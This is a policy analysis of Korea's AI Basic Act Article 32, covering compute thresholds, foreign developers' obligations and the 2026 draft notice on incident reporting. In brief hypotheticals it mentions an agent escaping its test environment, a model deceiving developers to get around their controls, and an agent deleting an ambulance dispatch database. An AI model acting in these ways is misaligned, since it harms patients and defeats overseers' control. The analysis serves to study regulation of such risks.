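On 31 August 2026 Ha Jung-woo, the new standing vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, called for a review of whether the national foundation model project was still viable and how Korea could narrow the gap with frontier models. Ha used to run Naver Cloud's AI research. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha also cited American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June as a reason for Korea to keep its own capability.

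Ryu said in October that the ministry had already begun rethinking the project in April, after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, and had consulted companies and experts until mid-June. They agreed that the scale of competition had changed (이, 2026, *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*). On 18 August, two weeks before Ha's remarks, the ministry said it was discussing a new kind of support for a top-level domestic model.

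The result was two projects. The existing competition continues with 1,000 chips per finalist, but its models are now meant mainly for particular industries. A new frontier project starts in 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of government investment (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Most of the money will pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The existing competition is unlikely to produce a system covered by Article 32, but the frontier project could.

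Bae told the Assembly that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the competition's two finalists, but that going from about 1,000 chips per company to more than 10,000 would have looked like favouritism. The ministry therefore decided to hold an open call and to invest in the winners instead of giving them grants. As of 23 October, it had not decided whether to set up a special company for the purpose.

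The Assembly appears to have kept the 9.4 trillion won that the ministry proposed for AI in 2027. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026) gives the same total after the plenary session of 2 December. The ministry hopes to choose the companies and start development in February 2027 at the earliest.

If 10,000 chips were ready in mid-February and each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a single run would cross the threshold in early December 2027. That schedule leaves no time to install the chips or test the model's design at a smaller scale. At the same speed, a run that began in October 2027 would cross it in July 2028.

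Vera Rubin chips should be considerably faster. 최 gives a headline speed of 3.5 × 10^16 operations per second, which matches Nvidia's figure for 4-bit numbers. Developers do much of their training with more precise numbers and never get the full speed. At a tenth of the headline speed, 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 33 days, so the October run would cross the threshold in early November.

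Private investment could bring more chips. Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, put the companies' share at 11 trillion won, though nobody has committed that money yet. If all of it went to chips at the price given in 서 (2026), *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, it would buy nearly 29,000. The combined cluster would then reach the threshold in 75 days, even at the slowest speed in the table.

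A Korean model could therefore cross the threshold in late 2027, though 2028 seems more likely. The developers may not want to cross it, however. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and aimed instead to come close to China's best open models. In *독파모, '프런티어 AI·산업 확산' 투트랙 재편…중국 넘는다*, 박 (2026) describes the goal as beating the open models of Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Training DeepSeek-V3 took only about 3% of the threshold compute. Newer Chinese models may have taken several times as much, but a developer that matched their efficiency might reach Ryu's goal and still have no duties under Article 32.

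Crossing the threshold would also require a much larger model than Korea's present ones. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would need about 417 billion active parameters, eleven times as many as K-EXAONE 2.0. It would be expensive to run, and Korean developers have so far avoided that expense. SK Telecom writes that it designed A.X K2 to answer quickly rather than to make the most efficient use of training compute.

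A late arrival might escape through the technology condition as well, if by then it was well behind the best foreign models.

### Whether the duty is empty at home

For now, Article 32 probably places no duties on any Korean company for a model it trained itself. Min complained in 2025 that very few models would meet the threshold, and Lee's Stimson Center paper reports that civil society groups find the Act's thresholds ineffective. Sangeun Lee's article shows that the charge of "virtually non-existent" regulation concerned the narrow definition of high-impact AI, the lack of duties on hospitals, employers and banks that use AI, and the delay in fines, rather than the threshold.

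Many people are exposed to these models. The ministry plans to spend 250 billion won in 2027 on a public service that will offer everyone in Korea chatbots and agents built on domestic models. It chose consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to run the service. It expects to rent about 2,000 B200 chips, enough for some 10 million users a day, but the computation used to run the service does not count towards the threshold.

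All four second-stage teams also published their models' parameters. SK Telecom and LG did so under a licence that lets anyone modify the models and use them commercially. Article 32 would require a covered developer to look for dangerous abilities before an irreversible release like this, but these four teams had no such duty.

The reply is that the ministry meant the rule only for frontier models, where new dangers are likely to appear first. Domestic models still have to meet the transparency duties and, in the listed fields, the duties for high-impact AI. The competition's results give this reply some support. In the August evaluation, the four teams averaged 22.5 out of 40 on the benchmark tests, and none scored above 30. If foreign models can already do everything a Korean model can, a safety report on the Korean model would reveal little new.

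But a ministry official said that one of those models, Motif's, had come close to the world's leading companies on difficult tests of coding and agent work, according to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"*. These are the abilities that matter most for cyberattacks. Motif 3 Beta has 13 billion active parameters, so it would have needed about 1,280 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. The official may have been kind to a team that had just lost, but if the assessment was accurate, a model can be near the frontier in a dangerous skill with far less training compute than frontier models use.

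Min's comparison with the EU is of limited help here because, on these estimates, the EU's threshold of 10^25 would not cover any of the six models in the table either. Korea would have to lower its threshold to about 10^24 to include the SK Telecom and LG models, and Solar Open 2 would still fall just short. That threshold would also cover many foreign models that are several years old, and the ministry has little money or staff to deal with them. It is therefore better to argue for covering domestic models on the basis of what a particular model can do, or how many people use it, than to ask for a lower threshold.

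Another problem with a duty that covers no Korean model is that the ministry and Korean developers get no practice with domestic cases. The first such case is likely to come from the frontier project. The government would then own part of the company submitting safety documents to the ministry, and the ministry would already have staked 4.7 trillion won on the model's success. Officials in that position may be reluctant to order a delay.

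The ministry could deal with much of this without changing the law. It is still deciding the terms for joining the frontier project, and it could require companies to meet the safety duties in Article 32 from the first day of training as a condition of the investment. Those duties would then apply by contract however much compute a model used, and the ministry could ask an outside body to check the results.

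## How the duties reach foreign developers

Since no Korean model with published figures comes near the threshold, Article 32 matters first to foreign companies. Most of the companies likely to be covered are American. They sell access to their models over the internet and train them on computers the ministry cannot inspect.

### From conduct abroad to a Korean duty

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct outside Korea that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. 이 (2026), a lawyer at the firm Yoon & Yang, explains in the column *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?* that the Act still covers a company with servers and offices abroad if it offers a Korean-language service or earns money from Korean users.

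Selling access in Korea to a model trained in Texas affects the Korean market, even though the training itself hardly does. Article 32 then requires the developer to manage risks across the system's whole lifecycle, including training. A developer could argue that Article 4 covers only conduct that affects Korea, so the ministry has no authority over safety work done before the Korean launch. That reading would remove most of the lifecycle duty, and a developer that releases a model worldwide on a single day could not easily separate the Korean part of its safety work from the rest.

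Once Article 4 applies, a foreign developer has the same safety duties as a Korean one, regardless of its size or how many Korean customers it has.

### Who needs a domestic representative

Size matters only for Article 36, which requires some foreign operators to appoint a domestic representative. It applies to operators with no address or place of business in Korea that meet at least one of four tests in Article 29 of the decree:

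- revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services in the previous year;
- an average of at least a million users a day in Korea during the last three months of the previous year;
- a past fine for disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation.

In the introduction to its translation of the Act, CSET writes that all foreign AI companies operating in Korea must appoint a representative. This is broader than the Act's requirement, which does not apply to many small foreign companies.

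The revenue tests appear to count worldwide sales, because only the user test mentions Korea. If so, nearly every company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 FLOP will meet one of them. An exception would be a new company that spends investors' money on a huge model before it has sold much. 이 points out that exchange rates matter too, because companies convert revenue at the year's average rate. A company with revenue of $650 million would fall short of 1 trillion won at 1,510 won to the dollar and pass it at 1,540.

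The test based on a past fine is circular. A small foreign developer has to appoint a representative only after it has received an order, disobeyed it and been fined, but a representative would have made the developer easier to reach when the order was issued.

The representative has three tasks. It submits the results of the Article 32 safety duties, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and supports the company's safety measures for high-impact AI. The last task includes checking that the documents are accurate and up to date. The Act does not require this check for the Article 32 results, so a representative could submit a developer's safety report without knowing whether it is accurate. If the representative breaks the law while carrying out these tasks, the Act treats the violation as the developer's own.

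A representative can be a person or a company, and need not be Korean. 이 reports that, according to the ministry's help desk, the representative must be able to communicate well in Korean. The developer gives the ministry the representative's name, address, telephone number and email address, and publishes the same details online. A developer that fails to appoint a representative faces a fine of 20 million won (about $13,000), whether it is the first violation or the third. 이 considers this strict because first offenders get no discount.

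Article 36 covers only operators without a place of business in Korea, and many of the large developers have offices or subsidiaries in Seoul. A ministry official told ZDNet Korea, in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (2026), that the duty depends on who actually runs the service, so a foreign head office that runs it needs a representative even when it has a Korean subsidiary. This reading is reasonable for a subsidiary, which is legally a separate company, but weaker for a branch office, which belongs to the foreign company and looks very much like a place of business.

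ITIF calls the revenue and user tests arbitrary. It wants the Assembly to remove them and apply stricter oversight only to high-impact systems, whether the provider is Korean or foreign. The tests are a poor measure of danger, but the representative's job is to give the ministry a contact in Korea, and domestic companies are already there. Under ITIF's proposal, the foreign developer of a covered system would also have no representative unless the system was high-impact too.

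### Which foreign models are over the threshold

The best public estimates are for models released in 2025. Epoch AI produced all three below.

| Model | Developer and release date | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Offered in Korea at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | About 4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (probable range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) | Yes |

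The Grok estimates draw on xAI's public remarks about its chips and how its successive models compare. Even if both estimates were double the true figures, the two models would still be well above the threshold. Claude Opus 4 could be above or below it.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 probably passed 10^26 as well. GPT-5 may not have, since Epoch AI concluded that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Newer and better models do not always take more compute to train.

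Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not normally publish their training compute, so any list of 2026 models above the threshold is partly guesswork. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are both plausible candidates.

The technology condition makes the older estimates less useful. Grok 3 is clearly above the threshold, but by December 2026 xAI could fairly argue that the model no longer uses the most advanced technology. The newest systems are the most likely to meet all three conditions, and outsiders know the least about how much compute they took.

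### Three ways into the Korean market

The first example is a hypothetical American start-up that trains a general-purpose assistant with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It has no office in Korea and earned 5 billion won from AI services in 2025. In March 2026 it launches a Korean-language service, and by August three million people in Korea use it every day. If the assistant meets the other two conditions, the company has had safety duties under Article 32 since the launch.

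The company does not yet need a representative, because the criteria are based on the previous year's figures. For 2026 it would have to send its results directly to the ministry. If the service keeps its three million daily users through the last three months of the year, the company must appoint a representative in 2027. It could hire a law firm in Seoul to file the documents, but its own staff would still have to run the tests and watch for accidents.

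The duties can also reach a foreign developer indirectly, through a Korean company that uses its model. For example, a Korean company might run a tax-advice app with two million daily users. The app sends each question to the foreign developer's model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and displays the answer. The Korean company is a deployer, so the safety duties for the model stay with the foreign developer unless the Korean company substantially modifies the model.

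A foreign developer may deal with only one business customer in Korea. Article 4 still applies on a natural reading, because selling access to a Korean company affects the Korean market. The user test is harder to apply. If the Korean company serves two million people, the developer could count either one user or two million.

CCIA (2025) asked the ministry to define "users" as the people who ultimately receive an AI product, excluding businesses that build AI into their own services. That definition might push a foreign developer over the limit of a million users. CCIA, whose members include large American technology companies, presumably did not intend this. A developer with a large API business will probably meet a revenue test anyway.

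The Korean company is also the easiest party for the ministry to reach. It has logs of its customers' prompts and the model's answers, which would help after an accident. It does not have the training records and may not know whether the model is above the threshold, so a careful company would ask the developer to state this in the contract.

For the third case, suppose a foreign laboratory trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the parameters for anyone to download. It has no Korean customers, staff or website. A Korean hospital group downloads the model and runs it unchanged on its own computers.

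Publishing the model literally affects users in Korea, so the ministry could claim that Article 4 applies. The laboratory could reply that it did not target Korea, and that if a free download were enough, the Act would cover every open model in the world. The word "affect" can be read either way, so a court would have to decide.

The representative rule also gives strange results here. If the laboratory belongs to a technology group with worldwide revenue above 1 trillion won, it may need a representative in Korea even though it sells nothing there. A small non-profit laboratory probably doesn't need one. It couldn't count its daily Korean users, because it doesn't see what people do with the files they download.

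Nobody in Korea would take over the laboratory's Article 32 duties. The hospital group uses the model without modifying it, so it has not become the developer. It may still have high-impact duties for its own medical use. Even a successful order against the laboratory would not remove the copies of the model already in Korea.

This gap may matter less for now than it seems, because the open models that Korean companies download today may well fall below Article 32's compute threshold, however Article 4 is read. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, one of the most compute-intensive open models with published training figures, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or 38% of the threshold, and DeepSeek-V3 took far less.

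### Finding out about an undisclosed training run

The ministry's simplest option is to demand the training records under Article 40, but it first needs reason to suspect that the system is covered. Answering such a demand is not one of the representative's three tasks, so officials may have to deal directly with the developer's head office.

Officials could start by estimating training compute from hardware. If a developer says publicly that it trained a model on 100,000 chips but gives no other details, they might assume a peak of 10^15 operations per second for each chip, utilisation of 30% to 40%, and a run of 60 to 90 days. The total would be between 1.6 × 10^26 and 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, entirely above the threshold. With 40,000 chips, the same assumptions give 6.2 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the model could be above or below the threshold. A press release about a data centre is weaker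 evidence, because developers divide their chips among several models and their customers.

Epoch AI's method of estimating compute from test scores is accurate enough to identify a model trained with several times the threshold. But it may not work for reasoning models, and most leading models now reason at length before they answer.

California's SB 53 provides better evidence of whether a model meets Korea's compute condition. The law uses the same threshold, counting later fine-tuning, and requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new model above it. A developer that publishes such a report has nearly admitted that its model meets the Korean condition. It might publish one out of caution for a model slightly below the threshold, but the ministry would then have a good reason to ask for the training records.

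ZDNet Korea reports that New York has also begun registering companies ahead of its AI safety law, which takes effect in 2027. The EU's notifications are less helpful because they go to the European Commission and the EU's threshold is much lower.

The other two conditions require evidence about what a system can do. The Korean AI Safety Institute had kept its evaluations private since it opened in November 2024. In June 2026 it decided to gradually publish more of them, including results for foreign and open models, as ZDNet Korea reported in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026). If the institute found that a foreign model could break into hospital networks, the developer would struggle to argue that its system posed no wide and serious risk.

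In July 2026 the Institute for National Security Strategy, a Korean research institute, recommended going further, with a national risk assessment based on models' cyber capabilities, in contrast to the Act's compute test, according to ZDNet Korea's *美, 프론티어 AI에 안보 고삐* (2026). This approach is more practical for foreign models because a Korean tester can buy access like any other customer, while only the developer can supply training records. But tests through customer access may miss what a model could do without the developer's safeguards.

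Kim Sung-won's bill, which 안 described, would avoid the problem, because officials could designate a dangerous model without knowing its training compute at all.

### Reusing a European or Californian safety framework

The developers most likely to have duties in Korea already write safety documents for other governments. Many follow a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission accepts as a way to meet the EU AI Act's duties for the largest models. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Much of this material would also be useful in Korea, but the three sets of requirements differ.

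| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | Korean guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | "Catastrophic" risks, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | Risks to life, safety and fundamental rights, including errors and bias |
| Account of a model's safety | To the EU's AI Office, usually by the time of release | Published at release | To the ministry within three months of deciding that the system is covered |
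| First incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 24 hours |

A developer's tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks would need almost no changes for Korea. But a framework written only for California would make a weak Korean filing, because it could omit harms that fall far below California's definition of catastrophe, such as a hiring tool's bias against women or a leak of medical records. The developer would have to add those risks and, preferably, tests in Korean. Its incident team would also need a Korean contact and a 24-hour procedure.

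The published version of a framework may leave out the details the ministry needs most, because California lets developers remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security. A ministry official judging whether a safeguard works would want the test results behind the public summary.

The ministry has not publicly decided to accept a foreign framework in place of a Korean filing, although the links to EU and NIST rules in its September 2025 drafts suggest that officials would welcome familiar documents. In October 2025, BSA asked for freedom to use recognised international frameworks such as NIST's, but it was probably thinking of high-impact AI.

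BSA also proposed that companies keep their safety documents and hand them over only when an investigation into actual harm begins. The ministry could not allow this in the decree, because Article 32 of the Act requires companies to submit the results. Accepting a European report with a Korean supplement would be much easier, because the minister could write that into the notice on the safety duties. This would save developers work and still give the ministry all the information it needs.

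### What foreign developers had done by December 2026

As of early December 2026, no Article 32 submission by a foreign developer was public, nor was any ministry inquiry or corrective order against a foreign developer. The Act does not require anyone to publish submissions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the duty has produced any safety reports yet.

In September 2025, the ministry was planning for companies such as OpenAI and Google to appoint local representatives, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. ZDNet Korea reported that by 7 August 2026 only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and completed its filing. Google had applied and was supplying further information, while OpenAI had not completed the process. No later appointment was public by early December.

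The duty to appoint a representative under Article 36 depends on revenue and users, so Anthropic would have had to appoint one even if it had never trained a model above the threshold. Its filing therefore does not show that the company considers any of its models a covered system.

OpenAI has a representative in Korea, but under the Personal Information Protection Act rather than the AI Basic Act. Digital Today reported that the privacy regulator had confirmed the appointment. OpenAI said it would also comply with the AI Basic Act's rule.

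People in the industry gave ZDNet Korea two explanations for the delays. The large companies had been talking to the ministry since before the Act took effect, so a formal appointment did not seem urgent. Some were waiting to see whether the rules would change. A bill that Cho In-cheol of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers filed in May 2026 would give priority to a company's own Korean subsidiary as its representative and require a named contact who is always reachable. A company that appointed a law firm now might have to redo the appointment.

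Privacy law already made the same change in October 2025, when it began requiring foreign companies with a Korean subsidiary to use that subsidiary as their privacy representative. Companies had six months to switch. Before the change, the regulator found 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had subsidiaries in Korea but had appointed law firms or other companies instead. A subsidiary has more to lose than an outside law firm if its parent ignores the government, so Cho's bill could make the representative more useful to the ministry.

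The ministry planned to meet the main foreign companies before the end of 2026, hear why they were late and press them to file. The National Information Society Agency, a public body, has commissioned a study on how to select representatives and define their work.

Voluntary cooperation has moved faster. On 17 June 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement with the Korean AI Safety Institute to cooperate on the safety of frontier AI and of AI in high-risk fields, as 박 (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화*. The agreement extended one that OpenAI had made with the ministry in October 2025. Anthropic opened its Seoul office on the same day, according to ZDNet Korea. Under such an agreement, OpenAI can choose how much safety information to share and can stop sharing it, whereas an Article 32 submission is a legal duty.

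### Trade objections and Korea's replies

The American government has complained about Korean digital rules, but the reported complaints do not mention Article 32. The US Trade Representative's annual report on trade barriers, published on 31 March 2026, has ten pages on Korea, three more than the year before. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Three More Pages on Korea's Digital Barriers*, its new section on AI concerned public purchasing, including limits the ministry put on bids to supply AI chips in May 2025.

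On 22 April the Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, told a congressional committee that the administration hoped to see "outcomes" from South Korea, Australia and the EU on digital rules that affect American companies. As The Korea Times reported, Greer's office was investigating them under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the United States to respond to unfair trade practices with measures such as tariffs.

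American trade groups and ITIF have objected to the safety duty itself, but it has not been their main concern. CCIA opened its comments on the draft decree with a list of serious problems that covered transparency, high-impact AI, impact assessments and procedure, but not the duties for the largest models. In 2025, *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, from the US Commerce Department's International Trade Administration, called the law both an opportunity and a potential regulatory challenge for American companies.

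Korea has replied publicly in general terms. On 1 April its trade ministry promised to continue close consultations with Washington over the issues in the barriers report, according to *South Korea signals continued engagement after US flags data, platform concerns* (Lee, 2026). The science ministry has responded to industry by regulating lightly and delaying enforcement, but it has kept the compute test.

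A stronger American objection would be that Article 32 discriminates against American companies in practice. The article treats all developers alike on paper, but on current estimates it covers American systems and no Korean ones. In a joint statement of November 2025, the two governments promised that American companies would not face discrimination under digital laws.

Korea would have a good defence, because the ministry took the threshold from American rules and California applies the same threshold to the same companies. The threshold is also high enough that it excludes several large foreign models along with the Korean ones. The defence would weaken if the government's own frontier project produced a model above 10^26 FLOP in 2027 or 2028 and the ministry treated it more leniently than foreign models.

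Korea also has to worry about losing access to foreign models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department demanded limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on national security grounds. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended both models for everyone, and the restrictions lasted 18 days. The Institute for National Security Strategy concluded that Korea must treat continued access to foreign frontier models as a security matter in itself. Because of this worry, the Korean government will hesitate to order a foreign developer to suspend a model that Korean companies depend on, whereas asking the developer for a safety report is much less risky.

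## The August 2026 draft notice on responsibility and incident reports

In August 2026 the ministry consulted on a draft of the notice that Article 32(3) requires. Unlike the January guideline, this notice would bind companies. It covers who is responsible when one company trains a model and another trains it further, which computation counts towards the threshold, and how quickly a company must report an accident.

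*Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026), filed by the trade association BSA on 24 August, quotes the notice's main provisions and objects to most of them. OpenAI and Microsoft are members of BSA; Anthropic and Google are not on its list. Many other members, such as Salesforce and Workday, sell business software that can run on another company's model. BSA therefore represents both companies that might train a covered system and companies that might become responsible for one by modifying it.

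### What counts as a risk and as an incident

Article 2(1) of the draft defines a risk as the likelihood of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights, together with the severity of that harm. The definition in BSA's Korean version of the filing also covers the whole AI lifecycle and refers to the "safety" of life and body. One of BSA's complaints is that companies cannot tell whether an infringement of the "body" requires physical harm. The Korean phrase points fairly clearly to physical safety, though it does not settle how bad an injury has to be.

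Under Article 2(4), a safety incident is a case where an AI's malfunction "or a similar cause" makes a risk come true or seriously harms public safety.

Only the part about public safety contains the word "serious". Korea's constitution protects a person's honour, along with equality, privacy, property and the choice of occupation. If a covered chatbot falsely tells one user that a named restaurant owner has a criminal conviction, then on a literal reading a risk to a fundamental right has come true, and the company must report it within a day. A chatbot with millions of users could make several such mistakes in a single morning.

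BSA is inconsistent about how severe an incident must be. It accepts at one point that the threshold is clearly high, but then warns that companies might have to report ordinary inaccurate output. The warning fits the draft's wording better. BSA wants the ministry to list specific harms instead, such as death, serious injury and major property damage. A list would be much easier to apply, but BSA's examples leave out fundamental rights, which the decree's risk condition protects. A smaller change would be to add the word "serious" to the first half of the definition, with a few examples.

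BSA also fears that companies would assess fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. The draft gives them little legal reason to do so, because its definition of risk does not depend on which risks a company lists. In practice, though, a company that never looked for a danger might be slow to recognise a resulting accident.

The phrase about malfunctions causes a different problem, which BSA does not raise. In the earlier example of the three hospitals, attackers used a general-purpose assistant to lock patient records, and the assistant did what they asked. The ministry could argue that it malfunctioned by failing to refuse, but that would be hard to defend if the attackers had split the work into small, innocent-looking requests. Officials would then have to fit one of the most worrying uses of a very capable AI under "a similar cause". The January guideline avoids this problem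 by listing harmful outputs and loss of control as incidents.

Near misses probably fall outside the definition too. If an agent escaped its test environment and engineers stopped it before it did any damage, no risk would have materialised. California's SB 53 covers some near misses. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody has been hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

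### Who answers for a modified model

Article 3(1) assigns the Article 32 duties to the developer of a covered system. It also assigns all of them to any AI business operator that turns an AI into a covered system by substantially modifying it.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 300 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, using 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The model is 10% below the threshold, so its developer has no duties under Article 32. A second company licenses the model and trains it on another 11 trillion tokens, mostly program code and records of how people maintain computer systems. By the 6ND formula, this takes

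6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.1 × 10^13) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, over the threshold. If the new system also meets the technology and risk conditions, the second company must manage risks across the whole lifecycle, although it did only 18% of the training. The first company still has no duties.

BSA objects that the company with the least information would bear full responsibility. Modifying a model does not give a company access to the original training data, the design, the test results or the original developer's list of known weaknesses. The company could hardly explain why the original developer kept attack code in the data. BSA would limit the modifying company's duties to the risks its modification creates, and says the original developer should not automatically be responsible for those risks either.

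Together, these two proposals would leave no company responsible for part of the danger. Suppose the base model already knew a great deal about software flaws but could not use tools well, and the second company taught it to use them. The ability to break into a network would come from combining that knowledge with tool use. The first developer would have no duties because its model was below the threshold, and the second could say that the model already had the knowledge.

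The second company can at least test the finished product, because red-teamers need access to the model but not to its training data. A fairer rule would therefore require the second company to assess and reduce the risks of the complete system, but not to justify somebody else's training decisions. It could ask for the base model's test results as a condition of buying the licence, though this would be harder with a model it had downloaded.

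The gap is smaller in the EU because its lower threshold of 10^25 would already cover the first developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The figure in this example is 22%, so the second company would not become a provider.

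According to 김, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said at a seminar on 16 November that the Act does not adequately address how developers and the companies running their AI should share responsibility. Jeong said lawmakers should consider the case of a model that was sound when the developer supplied it but became defective through later training or updates. Jeong also wanted companies to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident.

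### How often a modification would matter

BSA describes fine-tuning and adapting a model as routine work that could unexpectedly bring a company under Article 32. This is unlikely to happen through the compute condition, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. At that share, it would push a model over the threshold only if the model was already at about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company's 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cost around $28 million at the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, and a company spending that much would usually know that it is training a model.

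A company that modifies a model may still be unable to calculate the total compute, because many developers do not publish how much they used in training. If it adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to an undisclosed amount, it cannot tell whether the total exceeds 10^26. The order of the modifications also matters. If three companies in turn each add 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model trained with 9 × 10^25, the first two stay below the threshold, while the third brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26 and becomes responsible for everything.

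A cheap modification could have the same effect by making a model meet the risk condition. The film-restoration model in an earlier example was over the threshold but posed no wide and serious danger. If another company spent a few thousand dollars fine-tuning it to make convincing videos of real people, the new use could meet the condition. BSA overlooks this possibility when it writes that any AI above the threshold is in scope, although it lists all three of the decree's conditions elsewhere in the filing.

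Much would then depend on whether the modification was "substantial", a term the draft does not define. The guideline gives examples, such as retraining a third of the parameters or changing the system's scope or risks, and the ministry could copy them into the notice. BSA complains that the draft does not explain how it relates to the guideline.

The guideline and the draft notice may conflict. Under the guideline, a company that substantially modifies a covered system takes on the developer's duties. Under the draft, as BSA describes it, the duties transfer to a company that turns an AI into a covered system. A customer that modifies a model already meeting all three conditions has not done that, so the duties might stay with the original developer. The ministry probably did not intend this result and could prevent it by adding a sentence to the final notice.

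### Which computation counts

Article 3(2) counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". A developer may leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution" to improving the AI's capabilities. The table shows how this might work for a hypothetical developer with unusually well-organized records.

| Work | FLOP | Probable treatment under the draft |
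|---|---|---|
| Filtering 100 trillion tokens with a small model | 1.4 × 10^24 | Counts as pre-processing |
| Main training run, excluding lost work | 8.2 × 10^25 | Counts |
| Training lost when chips failed | 6 × 10^24 | Developer may exclude it |
| Trial runs that the developer abandoned | 5 × 10^24 | Arguable |
| Fine-tuning and practice in reasoning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Counts |

The total is 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP. Without the lost training, it is 1.004 × 10^26, barely over the threshold. If the developer also leaves out the abandoned trials, it falls to 9.5 × 10^25 and Article 32 no longer applies. The trials did not change any of the finished model's parameters, which is a good reason to exclude them. But they may have improved its capabilities a great deal by showing the engineers which design to use.

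Practice in reasoning raises similar doubts. A model may attempt the same problem many times and learn by comparing the attempts. Under some training methods, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, so a developer could try to exclude those failed attempts from the count. Counting all the practice would be more sensible, since nobody knows beforehand which problems the model will fail.

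The draft's test leaves it unclear whether the exclusion also covers the repeated calculations that developers use to save memory. In the earlier comparison of counting methods, hardware logs included these calculations and the theoretical estimate did not. They are part of the training process, but a developer with more memory could have produced the same model without them. BSA wants the ministry to specify what a "substantial contribution" is, and its complaint is reasonable on this point.

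BSA again asks for the duties to apply to models instead of systems. Suppose the second company had made two versions of the base model, one for code and one for documents, adding 6 × 10^24 FLOP to each, for a total of 9.6 × 10^25 per model. If the company put both behind a single chat window, the system's total would be 1.02 × 10^26, counting the shared base only once. A rule for systems could cover this product, but a rule for models would not. BSA's version is simpler to apply because developers train and keep records by model.

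A notice may not be able to settle these matters, since Article 32(3) covers how companies carry out their duties, not who has them. A company that came under Article 32 only because of Article 3 of the notice could argue that the ministry had exceeded its powers. Putting both rules in the decree would be safer. The deadlines for reporting incidents have a better legal basis, since reporting an accident is a natural part of responding to it.

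### An incident under the draft

Article 8(3) requires three reports. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, the company must report that it has occurred. The company must report its initial measures within seven days of that first report, and the results within 15 days of the first report. The last report must give the cause, the scale of the harm, what the company has done to remove any remaining risk, and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

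Suppose the notice is in force in 2027 as drafted, and the second company sells its modified model as an agent that maintains customers' computers. At 02:10 on Monday 5 April, a technician asks the agent to delete some old files. The agent deletes the live database of an ambulance dispatch centre. The technician restores a backup by 05:30, but by then several ambulances have set out late and a patient has died. The customer spends Monday looking for a fault in its own equipment, and tells the company what the agent did at 09:00 on Tuesday.

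The company suspects the agent at once, but takes until 15:00 on Wednesday to confirm from the logs that no human deleted the database. The draft does not specify whether "aware" means suspecting an incident or confirming one. The first report would be due at 09:00 on Wednesday under the first reading and at 15:00 on Thursday, 30 hours later, under the second. BSA wants the reporting period to start at confirmation, which would prevent false alarms but would also reward a company for investigating slowly. Starting it when the company has good reason to believe an incident has happened would be a reasonable compromise.

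The company plays safe and reports at 08:30 on Wednesday.

| Date | Step | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | First report | The agent probably deleted the database; a patient has died |
| 14 April | Report on initial measures due | It has stopped the agent from deleting files for any customer |
| 22 April | Report on results due | The agent treated rarely changed folders as old; a human must now approve deletions |

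Two weeks is enough to find the cause here, because engineers can give the agent the same instruction hundreds of times and watch what it does. That may not be enough time to establish the scale of the harm, since doctors could need months to decide whether the patient would have lived if the ambulance had come on time. BSA calls the 15-day limit impracticable and wants companies to file the final report as soon as practicable, with no fixed date. That would leave the ministry with little to enforce. The ministry could instead keep the 15-day limit and let companies add to the report later.

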